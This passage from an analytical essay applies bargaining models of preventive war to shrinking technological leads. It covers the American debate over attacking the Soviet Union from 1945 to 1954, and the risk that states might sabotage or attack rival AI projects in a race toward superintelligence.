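All of this assumes that the leader can attack at once. In practice it has to build enough of the weapon, train people to use it, plan a campaign and win. A lead has an *exploitable window* only if it lasts longer than these steps take. Bas and Coe mention in a footnote that a follower might get the weapon before the leader could mount an attack, but they set up their model so that this can't happen.

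Suppose the leader needs two years to win after deciding to attack. If its lead ends sooner, the follower catches up during the war and the leader fights at even odds, which makes the war worth only 40. The table uses even splits and the same discounting as before.

| Lead remaining | Value of waiting | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 54 | 40 |
| 4 years | 60 | 70 |
| 8 years | 67 | 70 |
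| 15 years | 74 | 70 |

A leader is most tempted to strike when its lead is of medium length, so the effect of faster copying on the risk of war depends on how long the lead was to begin with. If AI cuts a 15-year lead to eight years, the leader gains a reason to attack, whereas cutting a four-year lead to 18 months removes that reason.

A very long lead may only postpone the danger. After seven years, a 15-year lead will have shrunk to eight, unless the leader has fielded something better by then. A lead that never lasts more than 18 months doesn't pass through a dangerous stage.

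The time a state needs to win varies greatly between weapons. A state with a new kind of submarine might need years to build a fleet, so a rival that copied it within three years could remove the advantage before the state could use it. A state with a new software exploit could use it the same day, perhaps to switch off a rival's air defences for a few hours, but it would gain something lasting only if its ordinary forces were ready to move in. AI has done little so far to speed up production and training, which makes short leads hard to use. If AI sped these up for the leader first, a lead that is now too short could become long enough.

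### The American debate, 1945 to 1954

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and it knew that the Soviet Union was trying to copy it. In a private note in June 1946, President Truman wrote, "Get plenty of Atomic Bombs on hand—drop one on Stalin". Bas and Coe open their paper with the note and ask why Truman did not attack.

The idea had support in the armed forces. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes a December 1947 report in which a board that had evaluated atomic tests in the Pacific urged the United States to revise its idea of aggression and to be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent the report to the White House with the paragraphs containing this advice in brackets so that Truman would consider them carefully.

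Few officials argued for preventive war in public. In 1950 General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended it in an interview, and the head of the Air Force relieved him of his post. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace".

Some of this support was for something narrower than Fearon's kind of war. Gentile uses "preventive war" to mean striking an enemy that appears to threaten an air attack, and many of the officers he quotes were worried about another Pearl Harbor. An officer who would strike only after learning that the Soviets were preparing to attack isn't trying to stop a slow change in the balance of power. Anderson went further. He had helped write that merely building a force intended to destroy America was an act of war.

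Truman rejected preventive war. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," he wrote in his memoirs. President Eisenhower rejected it just as firmly in 1954. In *Learning From Ike*, Rauch attributes this to cold realism, since Eisenhower was willing in principle to use nuclear weapons.

One explanation for the restraint, which Bas and Coe attribute to Marc Trachtenberg and other historians, is that a war would have been difficult and destructive. The United States had sent most of its army home, had few bombs, and didn't know enough about the Soviet programme to destroy it in a limited raid. Soviet troops could also have retaliated against Western Europe.

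The military's studies support this explanation. In May 1949 a committee concluded that even dropping atomic bombs on seventy cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, notes that the planners wrote this assumption into their emergency war plan. According to Gentile, the committee expected the attack to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but thought it might make the population more willing to fight.

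In the worked case, a leader that is the only state with a terrifying weapon still has no reason to attack if the weapon adds too little to its chance of winning. Suppose that chance is 0.6 during its lead, instead of 0.8, and 0.5 afterwards. War now is then worth 50, while waiting is worth between 50 and 60, however short the lead is.

Critics of the cost explanation ask why the United States didn't prepare better. It greatly strengthened its forces within two years of the Korean War's start in 1950, and could have done so earlier. According to the Wilson Center, officials moved the expansion's completion date up from mid-1954 to mid-1952, which shows how much the timing depended on urgency and money. Silverstone, one of these critics, thinks moral objections mattered more, because American leaders believed the public would not support an unprovoked attack that killed millions of civilians.

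Bas and Coe suggest another reason, that Washington thought it had more time. American intelligence expected the first Soviet test by 1953 and thought it unlikely before 1951. A leader who believes this can put off preparing for war. But the Soviet Union, helped by spies whose success the Americans had underestimated, tested a bomb in August 1949, before the United States had acted.

If the Americans had known the true date, they could have spent two of their four years building up and still had two years in which to strike. In fact, they had not started to prepare. A leader that misjudges how fast its rival is copying can miss its chance to strike even when it had enough time.

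Bas and Coe admit that their model can't show which explanation is right, because all of them predict that the United States would be unprepared. Events after the test count against the idea that Truman was mainly waiting. In 1950 the Soviet Union still had few bombs, America was rearming, and Anderson and Matthews were calling openly for action. Truman and then Eisenhower still refused, so cost or principle must have mattered as well.

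VPM's *The Failure of Rollback and Preventive War* (2006) argues that nobody now seriously thinks the United States should have attacked the Soviet Union, which was weaker than it looked and eventually collapsed by itself. This gives leaders reason to doubt their forecasts of decline, but Truman could not have known how the Cold War would end.

### Why preventive wars are rare

The historian A.J.P. Taylor claimed, in a passage Fearon quotes, that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The political scientist Jack Levy thinks preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war. Both views can be largely right, because fear of decline may be present in most great-power wars even if most declines don't lead to war.

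Few weapons change the balance of power enough to tempt the leader to strike. In Bas and Coe's model, war can be unavoidable only if the expected shift in power is larger than what both sides together would lose by fighting. In their worked example, the shift must exceed 20 percentage points. A better drone that raised the leader's chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent would fall far short of that, even if a rival could copy it the next day. AI that halves the time needed to copy drones is therefore unlikely to lead to a preventive war over them.

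A shrinking lead also tempts the leader to strike only when the shift in power is close, because the leader avoids the losses of war for as long as it waits. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that sees only part of its rival's progress and waits until the rival seems about to succeed. In their model, the rival sometimes succeeds before the state expects it to, and the state sometimes mistakenly attacks a rival that was not close to succeeding.

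Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro have modelled an earlier stage, when the stronger state does not know whether its rival has a weapons programme. In their model, as Bas and Coe describe it, the weaker state sometimes pursues the weapon in secret, and the stronger one sometimes attacks without being sure that a programme exists. Debs and Monteiro attribute American restraint in the 1940s to the high cost of war.

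AI could make mistaken attacks more likely, because design work done on computers is easy to hide. If copying a weapon used to take ten years and might now take from two to ten, the leader has to worry from the second year onwards, and may attack a rival that is still eight years from finishing.

War can break out before either side has the weapon if one of them expects to lose the race. Bas and Coe apply this model to the Six-Day War of 1967. Both Israel and Egypt had nuclear programmes before the war, and in one recent account, Israel struck first because it feared an attack on its nuclear site. Other historians dispute how much the nuclear programme mattered, so the case is an example of how the model could work but weak evidence for it.

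### Sabotage of AI projects

When a follower copies the leader's weapon, the follower is gaining strength and the leader may be tempted to attack. In a race to build much more powerful AI, the follower may strike instead, because the leader is about to gain a great deal of strength and can't credibly promise not to use it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the great powers are already in this situation. *Superintelligence*, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, could speed up every later military invention. A rival would feel threatened whether the leader controlled such a system or lost control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to disable any project that comes close to building one. They call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

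A rival could start by spying on the leader, then have insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training of a model. It could move on to overt cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. The leader could not easily protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

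They don't expect the standoff to stay stable without effort. States would have to make clear which acts would provoke which response, keep large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services. They also want states to keep AI chips away from reckless regimes and reach understandings not to fortify data centres. They compare these understandings to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences and so kept both superpowers vulnerable.

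Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of such a race could dominate everyone else. If they are right, rivals have much less reason for sabotage. But states may act on the belief that the winner will dominate, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race. They would prefer cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence.

Others accept the premise but expect a worse result. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war shortly before one state succeeds. Sabotage might remove the cause of that war, or it might start the war. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary, but that depends on hackers being able to stop a well-guarded project and on the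 victim choosing not to retaliate.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than it looks, because a country that starts a nuclear war may lose its cities, while one that loses a data centre can rebuild it. If the leader is a year ahead and sabotage delays it by three months, it is still nine months ahead and now has a grievance. Sabotage has to be repeatable or very destructive to deter anyone for long. That is harder if the leader keeps copies of its model in many places.

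Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives a saboteur cover. It also means that a leader whose training run fails by accident may suspect sabotage and hit back. The leader might have little time to find out what caused the failure. Kempkey and colleagues attribute part of the restraint of the Cold War to leaders having hours to decide, and expect AI to shorten that time.

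Rivals would also need to agree on which projects are dangerous. Everyone can see a nuclear test, but the training run that produces a dominant AI may look much like the one before it. A follower could therefore attack what is only a commercial product, or wait until the system it wanted to stop already exists.

### If the follower expects to copy in time

A follower that believes it can copy the leader's AI has less reason to attack the leader. Suppose the two sides are now equal, so each gets 50, and the leader is about to gain an AI that would raise its chance of winning a war to 0.8. War now is worth 40 to the follower. If it waits, it gets 20 while it is behind and 50 once it has copied the AI.

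| Time the follower needs to copy | Value of waiting | Value of war now |
|---|---|---|
| Never succeeds | 20 | 40 |
| 6 years | 36 | 40 |
| 3.8 years | 40 | 40 |
| 1 year | 47 | 40 |

Faster copying that cuts the lag from 6 years to 3.8 removes the follower's reason to attack. But with even splits and no further advance to come, the same cut strengthens the leader's reason to attack a follower that is copying its weapon.

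The follower may lose much less through covert sabotage than through war. If sabotage could keep the two sides equal and the follower lost only 3 in total, it would be worth 47 to the follower, and waiting would be better only if the follower could copy the AI within a year. But sabotage can also destroy what the follower hopes to copy. Spies with access to a laboratory can steal a model or spoil its training, and if they spoil it, a follower that has been catching up through theft or distillation would lose its source.

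A follower that needs a year to catch up by copying is safe only if the leader needs longer than that to turn its AI into usable weapons and win with them. If the leader could disable the follower's computers within a month, it could do lasting harm before the follower caught up.

Standard theory predicts that a state that expects to grow stronger will keep the peace until it has done so. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that weak but rising states have sometimes attacked anyway, citing Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Confidence that it can copy the leader may therefore make a follower more patient, but doesn't guarantee that it will wait.

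The leader can also destroy that confidence. Better security, limits on chip sales and defences against distillation make its AI harder to copy, which protects its lead and weakens its own reason to strike. But they also give the follower reason to think it may never catch up, which is the case in the table where war looks best compared with waiting.
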